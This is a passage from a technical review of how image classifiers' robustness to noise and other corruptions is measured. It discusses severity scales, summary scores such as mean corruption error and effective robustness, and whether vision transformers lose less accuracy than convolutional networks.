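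| 2 | 12.8 | 0.137 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 0.036 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 0.038 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 0.042 | 0.404 |

By all three measures, level 3 is much milder than level 2, and even level 5 is milder than level 1. This is because the code for levels 1 and 2 moves three reference points of the picture by up to 10% and 20% of its width, respectively, which shifts or skews the whole scene. From level 3 on, the limit is 2%, and most of the distortion is local rippling. The measures show that the five levels are not steps along a single scale, but they don't prove that level 3 is easier for a network, since a classifier may cope better with a shifted dog than with a rippled one. Saturation, one of the extra corruptions, has a similar break, with levels 1 and 2 reducing the colour in a picture and levels 3 to 5 intensifying it.

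The three measures can also rank two distortions in different orders. Level-1 fog is stronger than level-1 Gaussian noise by 1 − SSIM (0.163 against 0.010) and by PSNR (13.9 dB against 22.3 dB, where lower means stronger), but weaker by LPIPS (0.206 against 0.329). Fog adds a bright layer that varies smoothly across the picture, so it changes pixel values a lot but leaves many edges in place. Noise changes pixel values less but adds fine grain everywhere.

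However, the SSIM values should be treated with caution. By the formula above, noise with σ = 0.08 should give a 1 − SSIM of about 0.12 in a window whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.15, and more in smoother windows. The published average is twelve times smaller. Becker and colleagues also list two versions of Gaussian blur with almost the same PSNR (27.5 and 27.4 dB) but very different 1 − SSIM values (0.003 and 0.081). The software probably computed SSIM differently for the two sets, so the large difference between fog and noise may be partly an artefact. The conflict between PSNR and LPIPS doesn't depend on SSIM.

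The second blur comes from software for image-quality research. Its level 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and its level 3 is about as strong, by PSNR, as level 1 in ImageNet-C, so a level means little unless the software is named. Other entries for the same software look like errors. Its impulse noise shows no change at any level, and its JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, which would require nearly every pixel to switch between black and white. Measuring the distortion before testing any model is an easy way to catch such errors.

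### Severity as a physical quantity

A physical parameter makes the best scale when an engineer can measure or set the same quantity on a real device. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone photographs. Its three low-light levels keep 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the photons, which are exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops (each stop halves the light). At 4.5 stops, none of the detectors found anyone in either of two datasets. An operator can compare that loss with a particular camera's exposure at dusk. The paper does not claim that any level matches a particular real incident, but a test on 300 real night photographs had a similar outcome, with 2 of 759 people found.

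Parameters in pixels are less useful because their effect depends on the size of the objects. At the strongest level of motion blur in the same benchmark, the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset, which has 4000×3000 photographs, and 16 pixels long in the other, which has 640×640 photographs. Most people in both datasets have boxes with an area between 32² and 96² pixels, so the blur is longer than most of the people in the first dataset and shorter than most of those in the second. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, avoids this problem by setting the blur length relative to the median distance between neighbouring heads in each picture. Noise in a network's weights has a similar problem, because the same σ can be small for one layer and huge for another.

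Physical parameters also can't be used to compare the severity of different kinds of corruption. A photon count can't be converted into a blur width, so labeling both "level 3" doesn't make them equally severe. Even within one kind of corruption, the same parameter value can affect two pictures differently, because the effect also depends on brightness and clipping.

### Severity as measured distortion

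Measuring how much an image is distorted puts different severity settings on one scale, and works best when the distortions are of the same kind. For example, it can match impulse noise to Gaussian noise by RMS change, or align two programs' settings when both offer five levels of Gaussian noise but use different values of σ.

It fails when the measure misses what matters to the model. Vinaykumar and Kamasani provide a striking case. They simulate smoke and dust with the same physical formula,

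I = Jt + A(1 − t),

where J is the clean picture, t is the fraction of its light that reaches the camera, and A is the light that the haze itself scatters into the lens. Smoke is grey and dust is brown. The two also vary across the picture at different spatial scales, and the dust has coarse grains near the lens. The declared measure of severity for both is RMS contrast, the standard deviation of brightness across the picture. At the strongest level it is 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust, and the average thickness of the haze is also similar. Yet YOLOv11, a convolutional detector, has a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust on SARD, the dataset with smaller photographs. Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, so it finds nearly seven times as many in smoke.

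This is strong evidence against using contrast to match the difficulty of different corruptions, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani also advise against. It is weaker evidence against using measured distortion in general. They measured contrast on 20 photographs from HERIDAL, the other dataset, so the match on the SARD photographs could be less close. Contrast is also measured from the hazy picture alone, while PSNR and LPIPS compare it with the original and might reflect the grains and the colour. Adding and removing each difference separately could show which one makes dust so harmful.

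Some corruptions have no good measure. Rain streaks add edges to a picture, while the veil of rain behind them blurs edges, so edge strength can rise or fall as the rain gets heavier. Vinaykumar and Kamasani instead use the number of streaks per million pixels. For rain and snow, Hasan and Peng keep properties such as contrast and colour saturation within the range measured in real photographs of bad weather. This makes the weather more believable, but it doesn't make rain and snow equally difficult. Hasan and Peng say that their levels are ordered only within each type of corruption.

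### Severity as human judgement or human accuracy

Severity levels can be based on how bad a picture looks to people. KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted photographs, has 25 types of distortion at five levels, with settings chosen to give equal steps in perceived quality. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) checked the levels against the original crowd workers' ratings. The mean quality score fell from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01 at levels 2 to 5, or about half a point per level. For 22 of the 25 types, the score never rose from one level to the next. By this standard, the KADID-10k levels are more orderly than those of ImageNet-C, at least on average.

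Ratings of this kind suit work on compression or photo editing, where the picture should look good. They are less suitable for testing classifiers, because a picture can look terrible and still be easy to recognise. For example, a strong green tint can spoil a photograph of a dog without making the dog much harder to recognise. Becker and colleagues found that, at the same nominal level, distortions derived from KADID-10k generally degraded an object detector's performance less than those from ImageNet-C. They attribute this to the sets' different purposes, since ImageNet-C is meant as a stress test.

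Judging severity is also hard for people who can't see the original. Goyal and colleagues showed 256 distorted pictures to three annotators with imaging experience and asked them to choose the correct type and level from four options. They got the type right 83.6% of the time and the level 69.9% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50% for each, because two of the four options always had the correct type and two had the correct level. Someone reviewing camera footage could therefore often tell that it is noisy, but would match it to a benchmark level less reliably.

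Human accuracy is closer than perceived quality to what a classifier has to do. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured it for 14 corruptions with 7,718 online participants. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The study converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16. For the severity scale, Shen and colleagues used visual information fidelity, VIF, which estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original is still available in the distorted picture. Their measure of visual change is

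Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF),

which runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for complete loss. Severity is thus a measured distortion in this study, and human accuracy provides the benchmark at each point along it.

As Δv increases, human accuracy falls slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable, so the shape of the noise made no clear difference to people at equal Δv. The networks' accuracy didn't differ significantly between Gaussian and uniform noise for Δv below 0.8, but above 0.8 they did better with uniform noise. Shape may have a real effect in very strong noise, or the two noises may not have been matched exactly in strength, since a small difference in Δv near the top of the scale can correspond to a large difference in σ.

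A human baseline is most valuable where a network will take over a task from a person, such as watching the road. It also helps to set the upper end of the scale, because if nobody can recognise the object, an error by the network is hard to count as a lack of robustness. However, an image can still contain usable information when people fail to recognise the object. Under Gaussian noise with Δv above 0.85, the three best networks, two ViTs and a ConvNeXt (a modern CNN), were more accurate than the participants. The participants had only a fifth of a second, while the networks had no time limit, so the position of the human curve depends partly on the experiment's time limit.

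Collecting such data is expensive, although Shen and colleagues suggest reusing one human curve for all corruptions that people can't tell apart. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, so it could not calibrate corruptions such as elastic transform, which moves the image content.

### Severity as the accuracy loss of a reference model

A tester can also pick a reference model and adjust each corruption until that model loses, say, half its accuracy. This puts corruptions as different as fog and noise on a common scale and avoids wasting tests on settings where every model scores near 100% or near zero. ImageNet-C's summary score, the mean corruption error, includes a related correction made after testing, which divides a model's errors by AlexNet's.

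The drawback is circularity, which an invented example makes clear. Suppose that a CNN and a ViT lose half their accuracy at these noise strengths:

| | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.20 |
| Noise B | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 |

The CNN has a specific weakness to noise B. If it is the reference model, the tester applies A at 0.20 and B at 0.10. The CNN then loses exactly half its accuracy under both, which hides its weakness and makes the ViT seem especially resistant to B. If the ViT is the reference, the tester applies both noises at 0.20, and the CNN's weakness to B is visible. The ViT does better under noise B in both tests, but the choice of reference changes which model looks unusual. The physical strengths in the table show that it is the CNN.

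Using a third model as the reference helps only partly. If AlexNet shares a weakness with other CNNs, a scale based on it will hide some of that weakness. The strength of the reference model can also affect which of two models ranks higher. If their degradation curves cross, the noise settings that halve the accuracy of a weak reference and a strong one may fall on opposite sides of the crossing.

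### Five fixed levels or a continuous scale

With five fixed severity levels, everyone can test on the same saved images, new results are directly comparable with old ones, and no one has to fit a curve. But five levels may not cover enough of the range.

ImageNet-C's severity levels leave out mild noise. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δv into narrow bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covered 43.6% of the range, its shot noise 46.2% and its impulse noise 38.5%. The Gaussian pictures were almost all above Δv = 0.5. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes the label of an image at distance r from the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ). For an image at r = 0.05, this probability is 0.6% when σ = 0.02 but 27% when σ = 0.08, the weakest level in ImageNet-C. The benchmark therefore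 has no data on the noise levels at which this image goes from safe to unreliable, even though mild noise is probably the most common kind in everyday photographs.

The omission can alter rankings. Shen and colleagues instead drew each corruption's parameter at random from its full range, computed Δv for every picture, and fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against Δv that never rises. Their score is the area under this curve, which is the average accuracy over the whole range. For Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures had higher ImageNet-C accuracy than one trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures, but a smaller area under the curve. Two versions of another ResNet-50, trained with a method called NoisyMix, had almost the same ImageNet-C accuracy but different areas. All four networks have the same architecture, so these differences came from training and the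 choice of scale.

A continuous test doesn't have to be larger. Shen and colleagues used 50,000 pictures for each corruption, compared with 250,000 in ImageNet-C. However, drawing parameters evenly does not spread the pictures evenly over Δv. Their shot noise pictures covered only 59.0% of the range, so the fitted curve relied on the clean accuracy to fill in most of the mild end. Averaging evenly over Δv also gives every amount of noise the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs. A test for a camera used mostly in daylight should put far more weight on small values, and Shen and colleagues allow for other weightings.

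A benchmark's strongest level can also be too weak. Becker and colleagues note that a detector may stay fairly stable up to that level and then fail sharply beyond it. They propose extending the scale in equal steps of PSNR or another measure, but existing software often has no setting strong enough to reach the new levels. For Gaussian noise, the limit comes partly from the software and partly from clipping, which prevents the RMS change from growing in proportion to σ.

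A longer list of fixed settings would combine most of the advantages for comparing CNNs and ViTs under pixel noise. Extending ImageNet-C's five levels downward by the same factor of 1.5 adds σ = 0.053, 0.036 and 0.024, and keeping the original five makes the results comparable with published ones. Each point on the curve should be reported with σ, the pixel scale, the image size at which the noise was added and the PSNR after clipping, so that another laboratory can reproduce the noise without knowing which software's "level 3" was used.

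## How should losses across severities be summarised?

To rank models, a tester has to reduce each degradation curve to a single number, and the choice of number can decide the ranking. Suppose that two invented classifiers have these accuracies, in percent, at ImageNet-C's five levels of Gaussian noise:

| | Clean | Level 1 (σ = 0.08) | Level 2 (0.12) | Level 3 (0.18) | Level 4 (0.26) | Level 5 (0.38) |
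|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | 74 | 66 | 48 | 22 |
| Model B | 74 | 72 | 69 | 64 | 54 | 36 |

Averaged over levels 1 to 3, model A leads model B by 72.7% to 68.3%, but over all five levels it trails by 57.6% to 59.0%. Both averages are correct, but the five-level average gives two-fifths of its weight to levels 4 and 5, even if the classifier will rarely encounter noise that strong.

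### Measures that use only the model's own curve

The table gives four common measures for the two models, with linear interpolation between severity levels where needed.

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, mean of five levels | A(0) − A(s) | 22.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Retention, mean of five levels | A(s)/A(0) | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Area under the curve, up to σ = 0.26 | average of A(σ) from 0 to 0.26 | 69.7% | 66.8% |
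| Area under the curve, up to σ = 0.38 | average of A(σ) from 0 to 0.38 | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| Half-accuracy severity | the σ at which A(σ) = A(0)/2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The accuracy drop can favour a less accurate model, because it has less accuracy to lose. Over levels 1 to 3, model B has the smaller drop (5.7 points against 7.3), although model A is more accurate at each of those levels. Retention, which is accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, partly corrects for this. A fall from 90% to 72% and a fall from 50% to 40% are drops of 18 and 10 points, but retention is 80% in both cases. Retention is misleading near chance level. When shot noise reduced Athreya and Rosen's ResNet-50 from 89.5% to 10% on ten classes, its retention was still 11%, although 10% is the accuracy expected from guessing. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing fixes this.

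The area under the curve measures average absolute accuracy over a range of severities, so the result depends on where the range ends. Model A has the larger area if the test stops below σ = 0.345, and model B does if it continues further. The area also depends on the severity scale, because plotting the same curve against σ or against PSNR weights mild and strong noise differently.

The half-accuracy severity doesn't have this problem, because changing the scale changes only the number assigned to the noise level at which accuracy halves, not the noisy pictures at that level. A model scores higher if it takes stronger noise to halve its clean accuracy. But the measure leaves out how accuracy changes before and after that point, and it can't be calculated if the model keeps more than half its clean accuracy at the strongest noise tested. The threshold is also higher for the model with better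 clean accuracy, at 40% for model A and 37% for model B. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, model B still does better, reaching it at σ = 0.29 compared with 0.25 for model A.

### Mean corruption error and the effect of AlexNet

ImageNet-C's summary score has to combine its 15 types of corruption as well as the levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the error E, which is one minus the accuracy. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

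CE = (sum of E over the five levels for f) / (sum of E over the five levels for AlexNet),

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs. A network worse than AlexNet can score more than 100%, as SqueezeNet does with 104.4%. The relative mCE uses increases in error instead:

relative CE = (sum of E − E_clean for f) / (sum of E − E_clean for AlexNet),

again averaged over the 15 corruptions. The mCE rewards accuracy on corrupted pictures, and the relative mCE rewards a small drop.

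Dividing by the baseline's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". The choice of baseline doesn't affect how models rank on a single corruption, since every model's error is divided by the same number, but it can change how they rank on the average over corruptions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which average 88.6% for Gaussian noise but only 56.5% for brightness. Reducing a model's error by one percentage point therefore lowers its CE by 1.13 points for Gaussian noise and by 1.77 points for brightness. If one model has 10 points less error than another under Gaussian noise but 7 points more under brightness, it has the lower plain average over the two corruptions but the higher average CE.

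By the same list, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise together have 17% of the weight in the mCE, compared with 20% in a plain average. In the relative mCE they have only 13%, less than the 16% for brightness alone. Brightness has such a large weight because it raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points, and dividing by a small number magnifies differences between models. Neither score is a good measure of robustness to noise, since a model can improve substantially on both without handling noise any better.

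The AlexNet and ResNet-50 results for Gaussian noise show how much the choice of measure matters. The ResNet-50 values below are calculated from the published CEs and AlexNet's errors, so they are accurate to about half a point.

| Gaussian noise, mean of five levels | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under noise | 11.4% | 29.1% |
| Accuracy drop | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |
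| Retention | 20% | 38% |
| CE | 100% | 80% |
| Relative CE | 100% | 104% |
| Error under noise / clean error | 2.0 | 3.0 |

ResNet-50 is clearly better by accuracy, retention and CE, and slightly worse by drop and relative CE. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern across all 15 corruptions. From AlexNet to the ResNets, mCE improved while relative mCE got somewhat worse. The ratio in the last row makes ResNet-50 look much worse because its clean error is small. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, uses this ratio under the name "relative corruption error".

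Papers also use the name mCE for different quantities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) does not divide by AlexNet's errors, so its mCE is a plain average error and its relative mCE is a plain accuracy drop. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) also uses the plain average, over 19 corruptions. ResNet-50's result for Gaussian noise would be 71% without the division and 80% under the original definition. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting the plain average error alongside the mCE and stating which set of AlexNet errors it used.

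### Effective robustness

Accurate models tend to be more accurate on difficult pictures too, so a new architecture can score well under noise just because it is a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects by comparing each model with what its clean accuracy predicts. Their effective robustness is

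ρ = A(s) − β(A(0)),

where β(x) is the accuracy under the shift that a typical model with clean accuracy x would have. They fit β to a set of baseline models as a straight line on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)):

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b.

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which keeps the predictions between those limits. For the two invented models, suppose the baseline for accuracy averaged over the five levels has w = 1 and b = −1. It predicts 59.5% for model A and 51.1% for model B, so effective robustness is −1.9 points for A and +7.9 for B.

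High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, because a change in training can raise it while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a treatment such as adversarial training changes a model's accuracy under the shift. In one of their tests, which looks for the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was negative, averaging −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models.

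For noise, the main weakness is the baseline. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots accuracy under Gaussian noise against clean accuracy for many CIFAR-10 models and finds a loose relationship (R² = 0.44). A linear classifier with weights v shows why. If the pictures in each class have covariance Σ, the classifier's output has variance vᵀΣv on clean pictures from that class. Noise with covariance cΣ multiplies this variance by 1 + c for every classifier, so clean accuracy predicts noisy accuracy exactly. Ordinary pixel noise instead adds σ²‖v‖², and the ratio of this term to vᵀΣv differs between classifiers. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore have very different accuracies under noise. With noise that had the covariance of CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93, as expected from this argument.

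Effective robustness is more informative on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C because the relationship is tighter for every corruption. Even so, a value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing the scatter around the line. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) counts a gain as significant only if it exceeds one standard deviation of the baseline models' residuals and the relative robustness is also positive. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since about one in six ordinary models would exceed it if the residuals were Gaussian.

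The choice of baseline models also affects comparisons between families. If the baselines are all CNNs, a ViT's ρ is its advantage over a CNN with the same clean accuracy. If they include many ViTs, the line moves towards the ViTs and ρ understates that advantage.

### Rank difference and the patch-size result

Kim and colleagues use rank difference, which needs no fitted line. It is a model's rank by accuracy under noise minus its rank by clean accuracy, so a negative value means that the model moved up. They justify it by assuming that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases. If model i has clean accuracy pᵢ and loses ρᵢ points per unit of noise, it crosses model j at a severity of (pᵢ − pⱼ)/(ρᵢ − ρⱼ). A model overtakes another by losing accuracy more slowly, so the rank difference for i is the number of models that overtake it minus the number it overtakes.

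Their conclusion that ViTs with larger patches are more robust depends heavily on this measure. The three medium-sized ViTs below share the same ImageNet-21k pretraining and 224×224 input but differ in patch size. The noise has a σ between 0.2 and 0.44, which roughly covers ImageNet-C's levels 3 to 5 and extends slightly beyond them.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop | Retention | Rank, clean → noisy | Rank difference |
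|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.30 | 85.7% | 145 → 118 | −27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.34 | 84.2% | 257 → 192 | −65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.40 | 80.9% | 719 → 392 | −327 |

The 32-pixel model is by far the most robust by rank difference, but the least robust by drop, retention and noisy accuracy. It never overtakes the 16-pixel model, and noise widens the accuracy gap between them from 3.82 to 5.88 points. The rank gap still shrinks, from 462 places to 200, because noise spreads the 1,174 models over a much wider range of accuracies, leaving fewer between these two.

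Rank difference has a reasonable defence here because, like effective robustness, it compares a model with others of similar clean accuracy. Interpolating between the published results, a model that stayed at rank 719 would have had about 52.5% accuracy under noise. The 32-pixel model beats that by 13 points, while the 16-pixel and 8-pixel models beat the accuracy for their own clean ranks by only one or two points. So the 32-pixel model is unusually good under noise for a model with 80.7% clean accuracy. This doesn't establish that large patches are the reason. The same pretraining may have made all three models fairly resistant to noise, while the large patches mainly lowered the 32-pixel model's clean accuracy, so that it was compared with weaker models.

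For a broader check, the other models in the same table include seven pairs that differ only in patch size (16 or 32 pixels) and twelve that differ only in input resolution, another factor that Kim and colleagues identify. The table in this section shows how many pairs support each conclusion under each measure.

| Measure | Larger patches more robust (of 7 pairs) | Lower resolution more robust (of 12 pairs) |
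|---|---|---|
| Rank difference | 7 | 12 |
| Drop | 4 | 12 |
| Retention | 1 | 12 |
| Noisy accuracy | 0 | 9 |

The resolution result is much stronger. The lower resolution has the smaller drop and the higher retention in every pair, and it usually has higher accuracy under noise despite its lower accuracy on clean images. However, in four of the nine pairs where its noisy accuracy is higher, the margin is under 0.4 points and could be due to chance.

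### What uncertainty to report

The result of a noise test varies somewhat with the sample of test images, the random seed used in training and the random draws of the noise. Each of these sources of variation needs to be handled separately.

The uncertainty from the choice of test pictures is the easiest to estimate. With n pictures and accuracy a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), or 0.22 percentage points at 60% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Treating the results of two such models as independent gives a standard error of 0.31 points for the difference in accuracy. But if both models were tested on the same pictures, only pictures that exactly one model labels correctly affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the pictures, the standard error falls to 0.14 points. Averaging over five severity levels adds no independent pictures, because every level uses the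 same 50,000 originals. A tester who estimates the error by resampling should therefore resample the originals, keeping all noisy versions of each together.

The training seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, has little effect on accuracy on clean images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a mean ImageNet accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, across 50 ResNet-50s that differ only in seed. Much of this spread may be chance, since *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds that seed-to-seed differences in clean accuracy are about as large as independent errors on individual images would produce.

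The same networks can differ much more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. At level 5 of ImageNet-C's pixelation, the 50 ResNet-50s averaged 19.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 pictures would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points, so the networks do differ in robustness. Their clean accuracy did not predict which would do well. The published standard deviations cover pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness, but not noise.

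Kim and colleagues trained several variants of ResNet-50 on small datasets, with five seeds each. On noisy photographs of pets, one variant averaged 38.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, but on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the same variant's standard deviation was 1.1 points. The effect of the seed therefore has to be measured for each task. Their ImageNet comparison uses only one trained network per configuration, which is another reason for caution about the patch sizes. If the drop varied across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single networks would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, more than the 1.04 points that separate the 8-pixel and 16-pixel models.

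The number of noise draws matters mainly for weight noise, because each draw affects every picture, so testing on more pictures cannot make up for too few draws. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the mean is 1.7 points with three draws and 0.3 points with 100.

The spread in accuracy between noise draws is also a result in itself, because each manufactured chip has its own errors and a buyer gets only one chip. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) tests a network on the whole test set once for each of K noise draws, then summarises the K accuracies with a statistic such as the mean or the "95% minimum", presumably the accuracy that 95% of draws exceed. Joshi and colleagues report the standard deviation over test runs, averaged over their trained networks. This measures how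 much chips would differ, but not how precisely the experiment measured the mean. A paper should say which of the two its error bars represent.

If an experimenter trains S networks and tests each with K draws of weight noise, the variance of the overall mean is about

V_seed/S + V_draw/(SK),

plus a small term for the pictures. Take a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds and 3 points between draws. Ten networks with 100 draws each give a standard error of 0.33 points, while one network with 1,000 draws gives 1.0 points from the same number of test runs. To compare a CNN with a ViT as architectures, rather than as two particular trained networks, an experimenter therefore needs several trained copies of each, however many noise draws each copy receives.

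## Do transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks on noisy images?

Transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks on noisy images in most published tests, but few of those tests isolate the effect of architecture. The first studies, in 2021, compared ViTs with CNNs that had a different training recipe and often a different size. In later studies that used the same recipe for both, plain ViTs still beat ResNets but had no clear advantage over ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows parts of its design from transformers. Nearly all of these results are averages over many kinds of corruption, most of which are not random noise, so there is much less evidence about noise alone.

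### The first comparisons and the role of training data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested ViTs and ResNets, each pretrained on one of three datasets: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; ImageNet-21k, with about 12.8 million; and JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent, for two pairs of models. The ImageNet-C figure averages five severity levels of 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus four extra. ResNet-50x3 is a ResNet-50 with three times as many feature maps in each layer.

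| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 (86M weights) | ResNet-50x3 (207M) | ViT-L/16 (307M) | ResNet-101x3 (401M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9 → 52.2 | 80.0 → 51.1 | 76.5 → 49.3 | 80.3 → 53.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | 84.0 → 65.8 | 84.1 → 59.9 | 85.1 → 70.0 | 84.5 → 63.1 |
| JFT-300M | 84.1 → 67.7 | 84.9 → 64.2 | 87.1 → 76.1 | 86.3 → 69.2 |

The ImageNet-21k row has the most informative comparison because ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3 are almost equally accurate on clean images. On corrupted images, ViT-B/16 is 6.0 points more accurate, and the larger ViT leads the ResNet it is compared with by 7.0 points.

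More data helped the ViTs more than the ResNets. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised accuracy on corrupted images by 20.7 points for ViT-L/16 and 9.7 points for ResNet-101x3. The effect of model size also changed with more data. With ImageNet alone, the large ViT was 2.9 points less accurate than the base ViT on corrupted images, but it was 4.2 points more accurate with ImageNet-21k and 8.4 points more accurate with JFT-300M.

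Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs are less robust than ResNets of comparable size when the training set is small. Their results support this for the large ViT but not for ViT-B/16. When both were trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 was 2.1 points less accurate than ResNet-50x3 on clean images but slightly more accurate on corrupted ones. It retained 67.0% of its clean accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the ResNet.

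Only four of the 19 corruptions (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) are random pixel noise. An average lead of 6.0 points could therefore exist without any lead under noise, if the lead on the other 15 corruptions averaged about 7.5 points. However, Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M were more robust than ResNets to most of the individual corruptions.

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, reached a similar conclusion using mean corruption error. They compared ViTs with BiT (Big Transfer), a set of enlarged ResNets, after pretraining both on ImageNet-21k. ViT-L/16 had a mean corruption error of 45.5%, against 58.3% for a BiT model with about a quarter more weights and nearly the same clean accuracy. At the strongest severity level, ViTs did better on every corruption except contrast. Gaussian noise at that level (level 5) has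 σ = 0.38, so this is one of the few early results that covers strong noise specifically.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems, because they largely measured the same networks. Both used publicly released ViTs, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues took their ResNets from the BiT project. A quirk in how those networks learned would affect the results of both studies.

Paul and Chen's results also show how much training can matter. Their table includes Noisy Student, a method that uses extra unlabelled pictures and heavy augmentation (random editing of the training pictures). Its mean corruption error was only 28.3%, and its inventors used it to train an EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The best-trained CNN in the table therefore led the ViT by more than the ViT led BiT.

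### Matching the size and the recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that such comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a ViT-B, which has 86 million. The two families also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs (complete passes through the training set).

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet for 100 epochs. DeiT (data-efficient image transformer) is a ViT with a training recipe that works on ImageNet alone, and the S version has about 22 million weights. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S, but DeiT-S was 9.9 points better on ImageNet-C. A ViT can therefore be more robust than a ResNet without a huge training set, provided that its recipe makes up for the missing data. This fits the earlier finding by Dosovitskiy and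 colleagues that ViTs trained on ImageNet do poorly without strong regularisation.

The two training recipes still differed in this first test. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent, a standard optimiser, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations. RandAug applies random edits to a picture, MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

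Augmentation alone can produce a large gap, as another experiment by Bai and colleagues shows. When an attacker pasted four patches of misleading texture onto each picture, ResNet-50 had 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S had 47.7%. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was also trained with RandAug and CutMix, so the transformer's advantage in that test came entirely from its training recipe. On ImageNet-C, however, they report that changes to the training setup had only subtle effects, and they attribute most of DeiT-S's advantage to its architecture.

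Transformers also kept their advantage with a longer training recipe. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), all models are about the size of DeiT-S and use DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe. DeiT-S was much more robust than ResNet-50. It was also more robust than a ResNet with depthwise convolutions, which filter each feature map separately, although the two had similar accuracy on clean images.

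However, training both families with the same recipe may not be neutral, because a recipe can suit one architecture better than the other. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) tested a consistency loss, which penalises a network if its predictions differ between edited versions of the same picture. The loss raised the ViTs' accuracy on ImageNet-C by close to five percentage points in many cases, but had mixed effects on ResNet-50. The best augmentation also differed between the families. Training both with the ViTs' best recipe would probably produce a larger gap than training both with the ResNet's.

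Bai and colleagues encountered an extreme form of the same problem in adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case perturbations. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, and the CNN recipe lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points. These failures may not occur in ordinary training, but they are a reason to compare the two families using each one's best recipe as well as a shared one.

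### Which CNN and which transformer?

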